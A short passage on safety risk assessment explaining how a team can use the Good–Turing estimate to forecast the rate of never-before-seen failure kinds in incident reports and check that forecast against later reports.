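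This approach also covers only the routes to harm that the expert has thought of. For the others, a safety team can still forecast how often new kinds of failure will appear, and then check the forecast. If the Good–Turing estimate is 3%, about three of the next 100 reports should involve kinds of failure the team has never seen. A much higher number would mean that the reports no longer come from the same distribution. The team would know within months whether the forecast was accurate, but not how much damage the next new kind of failure could do.
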